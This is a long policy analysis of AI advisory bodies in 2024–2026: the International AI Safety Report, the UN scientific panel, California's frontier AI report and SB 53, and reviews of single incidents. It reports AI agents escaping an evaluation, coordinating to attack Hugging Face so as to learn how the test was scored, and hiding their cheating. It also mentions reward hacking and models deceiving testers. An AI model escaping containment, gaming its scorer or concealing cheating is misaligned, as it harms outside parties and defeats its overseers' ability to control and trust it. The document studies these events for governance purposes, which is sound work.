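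The judgement that current systems "lack the capabilities" to pose a risk of loss of control also needed changing. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said in September 2026 that AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. He was speaking for himself, not for the report's contributors.

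The February statement is defensible under the strict definition, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, because OpenAI could still investigate its agents afterwards. But an official who read the statement in February could reasonably have concluded that AI agents could not yet escape and attack another company. The Academies' sentence about designing viruses "de novo" had the same weakness.

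The 2026 International AI Safety Report warned that models were increasingly finding loopholes in tests, and that outsiders knew especially little about the AI that companies use internally. Both warnings fit the July attack well. A government that had acted on the second might have required companies to report more about their internal systems before July. The report could not suggest this because it could not recommend policies.

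### Who used it, and who did not back it

Governments have given the report considerable attention. It was presented at the summits in Seoul and Paris, ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and Britain published the first edition's executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. It is much harder to identify a decision that the report changed. A summit sets a deadline for the report, but ministers there are not usually choosing between specific rules. And because the report makes no recommendations, a government cannot visibly adopt its advice.

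The United States did not back the 2026 edition, which lists the other 29 countries from the previous panel. Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department had been on the panel for the interim report and the first full edition, which came out nine days after President Trump took office.

The lack of a US nominee could not delay publication, because panel members only comment. American companies also continued to take part, and the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But many of the leading AI companies are American, and the US government, which has the most power over them, now has the least connection to the report of any government.

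### Complaints about its focus

Pouget and colleagues called the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI, but they criticized its scope and how it was produced. It covered only general-purpose AI, leaving out facial recognition and the algorithms that recommend posts and videos, which already affect many people. It discussed risks but not benefits. Most of the countries involved were rich, and Britain alone had set the rules. The report relied on published sources, with no way to use companies' confidential data or take comments from the public. One of the critics, Kwan Yee Ng, had helped to write the interim report.

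Bengio had already answered some of this in a note at the end of the interim report. He said he had kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest, and he invited evidence from companies and civil society for the full edition. Both groups reviewed the later drafts. The report also puts an asterisk beside every reference that an AI company published and every preprint for which at least half the authors work for one. The Academies' paper on cyberattacks needed a similar label for its Mythos score.

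The reply about benefits is less convincing. In the first full edition, the experts acknowledged that good policy has to weigh benefits against risks, but said that benefits were outside their scope. This keeps the report manageable, but an official deciding whether to restrict a model must look elsewhere to find out what the public would lose.

The report first widened its range of risks, as its critics wanted, and then narrowed it. The January 2025 edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and the gap between rich and poor countries. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues dropped most of these to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable AI. They argued that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN's new scientific panel would look at the broader effects. Pouget and colleagues had recommended much the same division in 2024,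 with a slower, wider UN report that governments would help to write and a faster, narrower one led by independent scientists. They thought a single organisation attempting both would probably do neither well.

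## The UN scientific panel on AI

The panel's first report came out on 1 July 2026. Forty experts produced it in four months, and no government had to approve the text. It was broad, as Pouget and colleagues had expected of a UN report on AI in 2024, but they had also expected such a report to be slow, with governments helping to write it.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They summarise existing research in a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it, and can issue shorter "thematic briefs" whenever they think one is needed.

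The panel may not study military AI, so it cannot help an official who is worried about another country's weapons programme. Negotiators made this limit more explicit as they revised the panel's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*. In the preamble to the second revision, from June 2025, they mentioned the non-military domain only to describe an earlier UN agreement. By the fourth revision, in July, they had applied the limit to all of the panel's work.

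UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended 40. The United States then asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour on 12 February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Two Americans sit on the panel despite the US vote, because members do not represent their governments.

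The panel first met on 3 March and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

### Independence without a rulebook

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have a light supervisory role over the panel and more say over who was nominated. Richer countries fervently opposed any way for governments to influence it. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies.

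Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself, whose agencies compete for money and for control of AI policy. They limited the UN to administrative help and wanted a group of agencies to provide it, rather than the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but that office still coordinates the panel's secretariat. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administrative matters, which gives the authors some protection.

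The negotiators could not agree on how the panel should work, so they adopted a vague text and left the procedures to the panel's members. At the IPCC and IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary (a meeting of all member states) sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting, approval and decision-making. On the AI panel, the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write and apply such rules themselves.

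This saved a lot of time. An IPBES assessment takes about three years, and an IPCC cycle takes longer. According to Oweke, the AI panel's thematic briefs get even less scrutiny than its annual reports. But outsiders cannot tell whether a panel has followed its rules unless they can read them. On the day of the vote, Britain urged the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) found no such explanation in July, either in the panel's report or in the documents on how the panel is organised.

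### Four months, seven subjects

The panel's members met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 online meetings. In describing this process, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) mentioned no outside reviewers and said wider consultation with external experts would come later. It called the report "preliminary" and plans a full one for May 2027.

The report covers seven subjects: the science of AI; its uses in fields such as health and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. The panel mainly concluded that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems and choose most of the results that governments see. Models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some have deceived their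 testers. The panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but found that people rarely measure whether they work.

The panel also concluded that access to AI does not guarantee benefits. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, which saved patients' sight because clinics were already in place to treat them. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved practice scores in maths by 48%, but the students did worse when tested later. A version that gave guided hints improved practice scores by 127% and reduced the harm to later test results. These findings are useful to health and education ministers, who would find little like them in the International AI Safety Report.

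Control of AI is concentrated in a few places. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. The panel also cited an estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions about governing AI.

### How sure was the panel?

The members called the text a "broad consensus" and wrote that nobody was expected to endorse every point. This is weaker agreement than in an Academies consensus study, where everyone signs the text. The panel printed no dissents and had no fixed scale for words such as "likely". But it listed seven areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including how far AI helps private individuals or groups to make biological weapons.

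The panel handled disagreement best on the economy. Cautious forecasts put AI's contribution to productivity below 1% over ten years. Others put the extra economic growth at 5% to 7% in that time. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel explained that the forecasts rest on different assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and whether it creates new kinds of work. It cited a survey in which most of the disagreement was about how labour markets would absorb AI, not how fast AI would advance. A finance ministry could use that to decide which statistics to collect.

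The panel did much worse on the risk of losing control of AI. It wrote that this risk "grows significantly" as AI systems are given more autonomy, but it gave no probability and did not mention the experts who think the danger is remote. The International AI Safety Report had described three camps in January 2025. Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had played down disagreements it was mandated to document, and on this subject they were right. Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* reports Bengio discussing how hard it is to reach scientific consensus on AI's risks and benefits, so he was aware of the problem.

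The report shows signs of haste. The members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", when they presumably meant "unanimous". The summary compares jobs in 2018 with jobs in 1945, but the economy chapter gives the earlier year as 1940 and applies the figure only to the United States. The members also repeated the 83.1% CyberGym score that had embarrassed the Academies a week earlier, again without saying who measured it.

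The panel's warning about control has nevertheless held up well. The panel wrote that there were no scientific guarantees that AI agents would follow instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had been more reassuring about current systems in February. The UN panel had five more months of evidence, which probably explains most of the difference.

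### One hour in Geneva

The panel had to finish by July because the General Assembly had told it to present its findings at a new yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. More than 3,000 people attended the first one in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The panel had an hour-long slot in the programme on the first morning.

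Delegates had five days to read the report, but they had no decision to make, because the Dialogue produces only a summary by its co-chairs. The main themes in Geneva were narrowing the gaps between countries, building skills and infrastructure, human rights, child safety and international cooperation. Most of these match the panel's report, but they also match the agenda the General Assembly set almost a year before the report existed. Child safety was not on that agenda, and the panel wrote about it at length. But many other organisations were also campaigning on it, so its inclusion is weak evidence that the panel changed anyone's priorities.

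### Company employees and donors

By Oweke's count, four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two of them, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Given these ties, Oweke doubted that the panel could stay free of the industry's influence.

The usual reply is that a panel on AI needs people who have worked on it recently, and that four members cannot outvote 36. All members must promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. They must also disclose their conflicts of interest to the UN, but the public cannot read the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues noted that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its authors' declarations confidential and has a committee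 review them. They recommended that the AI panel publish its members' declarations and also set up a committee with rules on when members must step aside. These steps would be cheap and would not slow the work much.

The panel's funding raises a similar problem. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave the panel money or help in kind. The panel named these donors but did not disclose the amounts or any conditions. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest involving donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Four days earlier, the panel had published a severe assessment of OpenAI's agents, so any donor influence had not made it lenient towards that company. Readers still need the amounts, because a donor can affect which subjects a panel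 chooses as well as what it concludes.

Tucker and colleagues were less convincing when they wrote that the panel had put frontier AI and catastrophe first and covered everyday harms in little depth. The summary's discussion of risks begins with child sexual abuse images, flattering chatbots and disinformation before turning to catastrophe. Two of the seven subjects are mainly about rights, culture and children. Dignum had also served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism came from someone who wanted the panel to succeed.

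### Who is responsible for a lying chatbot?

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected to the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". It dropped those words in 2023. The UN panel went further and described AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or who sets them.

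Salvaggio argued that this wording affects the rest of the report. The panel wrote, for instance, that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning a habit of flattering their users. But companies strengthened this habit by training the chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and then released the chatbots. A regulator who blames the chatbot may not think to ask about the training. Many small countries have no AI researchers of their own and may copy the panel's wording into law.

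He is right about that sentence and others like it, but he overstates how much the panel hid the people involved. As he acknowledged, the panel also wrote that the main causes of harm are "design and deployment decisions". It said much the same about AI's power to persuade, and noted that private firms make most of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

His objection is weakest where AI behaves in ways its developers did not intend. He wrote that models did not learn to lie, because developers had prompted them in ways that allowed it. That may describe some laboratory tests, but it poorly describes agents that break into another company against their instructions. OpenAI can be responsible for such an attack without having wanted it. The panel could have covered both cases by saying that companies train AI systems and sometimes get behaviour they did not choose.

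### Two reports with the same chair

Bengio's two reports overlap in content as well as leadership. The UN panel cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report for several of its central claims, including those about the evidence dilemma, the dependence of safety on developers' goodwill and the weakness of current governance. A warning that appears in both reports should therefore not count as two independent confirmations.

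Some overlap does no harm, because the reports have different readers. The other report had also left AI's broader social effects to the UN panel. But the panel then made loss of control, a subject clearly within the other report's scope, the topic of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel announced the brief in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

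### Does AI need an IPCC?

People who want to copy the approach used for climate care most about shared ownership, which makes a report hard for governments to dismiss. Shared ownership matters more for AI than it did for climate because most countries cannot test the leading models and would otherwise depend on what American and Chinese companies tell them. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* contrasted the panel with a G7 meeting in June where a few leaders met with technology executives, and argued that shared scientific foundations make "durable action possible".

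Pouget and colleagues, who worked with the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University, had proposed two reports because they doubted that one body could be fast, technically deep and politically legitimate at once. Negotiating a text with nearly 200 governments takes years, and a small group of specialists that skips the negotiation cannot claim to speak for those governments.

Events so far mostly support Pouget and colleagues, although they were wrong to expect the UN to be slow. The panel was quick because it gave up the features that make the IPCC slow and authoritative, such as a plenary and line-by-line approval. It also gave up depth. A single three-page chapter covers both the environment and security, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and much of the technical argument comes from other people's assessments. The panel has wide political support, but not from the country with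 most of the computing power, which voted against it before it had written anything.

Supporters of shared ownership can fairly answer that nobody has tried their model yet, since governments approved the panel's members but did not negotiate its text. But if the United States had negotiated every line, the panel would probably have published nothing by July, or something much vaguer.

Governments keep one form of control through the General Assembly, which may decide whether to continue the panel during the session that begins in September 2027, months after the first full report is due. The members will write about AI in the United States and China knowing that both countries will take part in that decision.

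## California's expert report on frontier AI and the law that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked for expert advice on the day he vetoed one AI safety bill, and he signed another exactly a year later. By contrast, the UN panel reported in Geneva, where nobody had a decision to make. California is the clearest case of AI advice followed by legislation, but it is much harder to show that the advice caused the law.

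### From a veto to a law in a year

The vetoed bill was SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to write safety plans before training them, keep the ability to shut them down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. On 29 September 2024, in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Governor of California, 2024), Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. In his veto message, quoted in the July 2025 analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI.

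He asked three people to lead that work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In December 2024 they promised a draft in the first quarter of 2025 and a final report by summer (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2024). They published both on schedule, the draft on 18 March and the final report on 17 June.

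Three weeks later Wiener announced that he was expanding another bill, SB 53, to draw on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The advice came less than nine months after the request, in time to inform the law. Newsom's promise to work with the Legislature on the subject in its next session helped by giving the experts a deadline.

### How the group worked

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) has 23 authors, nearly all from the three leads' institutions. Two of the authors were the lead writers. Another 24 people, including Yoshua Bengio, reviewed the draft, though several of them also worked at Stanford or Berkeley. The report includes no dissent and no mention of a vote, so readers can't tell whether all 23 authors agreed with every recommendation.

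Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would harm American innovation, and her AI start-up had raised $230 million, as Fortune (2024) reported. The Academies might well have treated the company as a conflict of interest. Her views may help explain why the group favoured disclosure over limits on releasing models, but so might the weak evidence about severe risks.

The group was more open about criticism than the Academies are. It received more than 60 comments on the draft, with universities, industry and civil society each supplying at least a quarter. The final report summarises the objections without naming who made them. For example, some commenters thought the amount of computing used to train a model was a useful test of which models to regulate, while others wanted the group to reject it more firmly. The group said it disagreed with many of the criticisms but seldom explained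 why.

### Severe risks without direct evidence

Bommasani and colleagues relied mainly on the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 for the state of the science. Like that report, they separated harms with clear evidence, such as scams and violations of privacy, from risks with "unclear but growing" evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. They reported that experts' timelines for the second group ranged from months to decades, but they didn't say which experts were right or give probabilities.

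The California Report on Frontier AI Policy advised officials to consider marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. It also recommended policies that would produce better evidence, such as requiring companies to disclose their tests and report accidents. This is a sensible response to the evidence dilemma, because disclosure is a fairly light burden if the danger turns out to be small. It is much less adequate if the danger is real and close, because a company can disclose a risk without reducing it.

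The California Report on Frontier AI Policy also argued that evidence of a risk need not be harm that has already happened. It said that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do terrible damage. This comparison is too generous to AI forecasts, because physicists can predict an explosion from well-tested theory, while the report itself called the scientific foundations of modern AI immature.

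They also used history as evidence. By the 1950s there was strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. The companies publicly stressed uncertainty and lobbied for a weak warning label, which appeared in 1966. In 1998 they agreed to a legal settlement costing them at least $200 billion over 25 years. Oil companies likewise cast doubt on global warming in public while privately predicting it quite accurately. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should require disclosure early and have outsiders check what companies say.

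Some commenters replied that AI companies already publish safety reports, which tobacco companies did not. The report answered that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives. Its choice of cases is a bigger problem. The three main examples were tobacco, fossil fuels and the early internet, whose designers neglected security. The danger was real in all three, so readers cannot learn from them how often early warnings are wrong. Gene splicing would have been a useful addition, because the feared hazards never appeared and the strict rules still lasted for years. But the tobacco and fossil fuel cases show that companies may hide what they know when the truth would cost them money, which is a good reason to require disclosure even when nobody is sure how large the danger is.

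### What changed after the draft

The final report says that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the draft was published in March. In April, OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, and in May, Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The report also cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists, and signs that models could often detect when they were being tested. It acknowledges that much of this evidence came from the companies' own reports.

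The final report also changed some of the draft's advice. It paid more attention to AI that companies use internally, discussed protecting whistleblowers who are not employees, and argued more strongly against using training computation as the only test of which models to regulate. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), staff at the Institute for Law & AI had warned that limiting companies' legal liability would be "a risky bet". The final report makes clear that the legal protection it proposes is for outside researchers who test models, not for the companies that build them.

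### Three recommendations in the law

The committee's two analyses make it possible to compare the report with an earlier version of SB 53 and with the law Newsom signed:

| Subject | Expert report, June 2025 | Bill before the late cuts | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers should disclose them | Large developers publish safety plans and test results | Large developers publish safety plans and summaries of test results |
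| Risks from internal use | Policy should cover them | Developers publish their assessments | Developers send the state confidential summaries |
| Outside checks | Third-party assessment, with legal protection for researchers | Yearly audits from 2030 | Developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Loss-of-control incidents | Begin with a narrow list of harms, then review it | Report those that cause death, injury or financial damage | Report those that cause death or injury |
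| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious safety risks |

The law's transparency rules follow the report most closely. The law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers that also earn over $500 million a year have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, or pay up to $1 million for each violation. But the law doesn't set a minimum standard for the plan, so a company that promises little can comply easily.

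The law follows the report's advice on incident reporting only in part. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Members of the public may also report incidents, and Bommasani and colleagues had recommended this mix of compulsory and voluntary reporting. They had also advised starting with a narrow definition of an incident, because too many reports can hide the important ones, and revising it as agencies learned more. The law's definition is narrow, but no agency has the power to widen it. The law requires a yearly review of which models and developers it should cover, but not of which incidents developers must report.

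SB 53 protects some whistleblowers who report a serious danger even if their company has broken no law, as Arnold and colleagues had urged. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who was eligible. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report illegal conduct, so "illusion" is too strong. But SB 53 does not protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law.

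### Did the report cause the law?

The Legislature praised the working group in the law's opening section and repeated several of its principles almost word for word. This suggests that the drafters read the report, but those passages don't require anyone to do anything.

The yearly review is better evidence of the report's influence. In that review, the Department of Technology has to consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can check. Bommasani and colleagues had listed nearly the same three considerations for choosing a threshold, and all three were in the bill by early July. They could have come from earlier research that the report cites, but the timing makes the report the more likely source.

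The committee said that SB 53 "seeks to implement" the group's recommendations, and Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* made a similar claim. Both Wiener and Newsom had reason to emphasise the connection. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had requested, and signing it let him say he had waited for the science.

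Much of the law could also have come from sources other than the report. Wiener's first bill had already called for safety plans, and leading AI companies were publishing such plans voluntarily. SB 53 already dealt with whistleblowers before Wiener expanded it. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it.

Opponents' influence is easier to document. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and other business associations demanded changes. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed cuts made "to address opposition concerns". The Legislature removed the audits and the protection for contractors, made assessments of internal use confidential, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Several of these cuts moved the bill further from the experts' recommendations.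 Winshell (2025) also reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the law.

The report probably affected what Newsom was willing to sign more than what Wiener wanted to propose. But Newsom might have signed SB 53 without any report, because it was much weaker than SB 1047. Settling this would take records of what Newsom and his staff discussed, or evidence of what they would have accepted before the draft came out, since the text of the law isn't enough.

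### The law in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the law's first year, and the law did not cover the attack. Pho (2026) reported that Wiener called this a mistake, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Developers generally have to report an incident only if it causes death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They also have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The July 2025 version of the bill might have covered the attack, because it included loss of control that caused financial damage.

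In this case, the experts' advice looks better than the law. The experts had written that oversight of internal testing was critical, and OpenAI's agents had been in an internal test. Under SB 53, large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential, so the public cannot find out whether OpenAI's summaries contained any warning.

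In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Governor of California, 2026). The experts had helped him justify a disclosure law, but he apparently went further only because of real incidents.

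The fullest study of how to carry out the law is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It calls SB 53 a "critical first step" but says that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The study is not independent, because Scott Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 report and his co-authors include Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic.

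They also write that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that both states have enacted laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. But Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, that both states were already considering such bills, so California may have influenced the final versions but did not give those states the idea.

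The state will publish its first yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports in 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported, or whether the state has acted on them.

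## Reviews of single AI incidents and discoveries in 2026

Three groups assessed the Hugging Face breach within ten weeks of it, while California will not publish its first summaries of AI incidents until 2027. In November, a group of cryptographers assessed a mathematical discovery by AI the same day it became public. Each group had to explain only one event rather than a whole field. The cryptographers reached a firm answer almost at once, but experts still disagree about what kind of failure the breach was.

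### Three accounts of one breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face without being told to, mostly to learn how the test was scored.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. OpenAI published its full account, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study AI risks, published their own analysis, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September. The brief's web page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the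 Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research as the brief's evidence.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | The company | Three outside researchers | A panel of 40 experts |
| Access | Its own records and staff | Six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 agent transcripts | Published accounts and research |
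| Outside check | The security company CrowdStrike, which OpenAI engaged, validated key findings | OpenAI commented and could redact | No UN approval; released unedited |
| Main conclusion | Some early signals could have triggered a faster response | Agents cooperated on a large scale to cheat the test | Stopping these agents does not show that people can control more capable ones |

Only OpenAI could cover the whole period, including its own mistakes. Its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 passwords and other secrets stored at OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded agents in training for using methods it had not intended, which can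 reinforce the habit, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. A company has little reason to invent such admissions, although it can choose which ones to make.

METR could say much more about what the agents did and why, because the investigators studied over 70,000 messages and files, along with the agents' private reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated, and that those who joined the attack mainly wanted clues about the automated scorer. Many tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, but they rarely seemed to want to deceive people. This difference is hard to see in server logs, and it matters for judging how dangerous the agents were.

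The investigators could not read so much material, so they relied on AI assistants. The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, although Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, put its share of the activity at roughly 5%. METR acknowledged that the assistants had made errors that the investigators missed for some time. One assistant described an agent that had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in misleadingly mild terms.

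### What happened and what might follow

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considered the breach alongside other research and reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar dangers, but it had no new evidence about the breach itself. The panel said in its press release that the brief separates what the incident shows from "possible future trajectories". It found that agents in the incident had broken out of their restrictions, cheated and tried to hide it. It also examined how the same mechanisms could cause more serious harm in more capable agents, but gave no probability or date.

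This handles an uncertain danger better than the bare warning in the panel's July report about losing control. An official can accept the account of the breach without accepting any forecast. The press release blurs this distinction, however, by declaring that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident at a company whose staff had let the test continue after an alert cannot establish such a general claim.

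The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The breach did not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*. It arguably met the panel's, at least for a few days, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The panel itself called the breach a warning of one possible route to loss of control. Much of the difference between the two reports is in their definitions, though a minister who read both might think that the experts disagreed about the facts.

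In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model. They also asked why the panel had chosen this case for its first brief. The alert on 27 June supports their main objection. But the panel did say that the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern was that training can give agents goals their developers did not choose, and that concern would remain even if OpenAI had stopped the test in June. The two explanations are compatible, because better security would have contained these agents and better training might have reduced the behavior that needed containing.

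The panel's emphasis may also reflect the evidence it had. OpenAI had let outsiders study its agents' behaviour but not its safeguards or its response, so the best independent evidence was about the agents.

### A cryptographic attack and a same-day answer

A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet, so governments are moving to "post-quantum" systems designed to resist one. Two of the main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. To break them, an attacker has to solve a problem such as finding the grid point nearest to a given location. The lattices in both standards have extra algebraic structure, which makes the systems more efficient but may give attackers a pattern to exploit.

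In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken widely used encryption. Amid the rumours, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced a panel of 21 cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), then clarified that it was "not an Anthropic group" (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). The group's website did not explain how it would choose incidents or publish findings, or whether it had formal authority. CIRG lists members from universities in the United States, Europe and Asia and from companies such as IBM, all serving in a personal capacity.

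On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on results that unreleased Claude models had produced. One described a quantum attack on structured lattices, and the other three strengthened the case for unstructured ones. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) could appear the same day because on 16 November Anthropic had shared the results with several of the cryptographers who wrote it.

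They had to explain why an important theoretical advance posed no practical threat. The cost of the new attack grows roughly as

n^(poly(k) · log n)

Here *n* is the size of each structured block in the lattice, *k* is the number of blocks, and poly(*k*) is an expression that grows with *k*. If *k* stays fixed, the attacker's work grows surprisingly slowly as *n* increases. In a simplified version where the attack takes n^(log₂ n) steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by about 131,000 (2¹⁷). If the attack took 2ⁿ steps, which is closer to what cryptographers had expected, the same doubling would multiply the work by 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number.

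But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and add blocks to increase security, so the attack's main advantage does not apply to them. CIRG calculated that breaking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need far less computation and are still wholly impractical.

The cryptographers therefore concluded that the attack falls "far short of compromising" the standards. They thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, and said the key question was whether these would make real systems easier to break. They advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they could support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace. They wanted standards bodies to approve more varied designs, even if some were less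 efficient.

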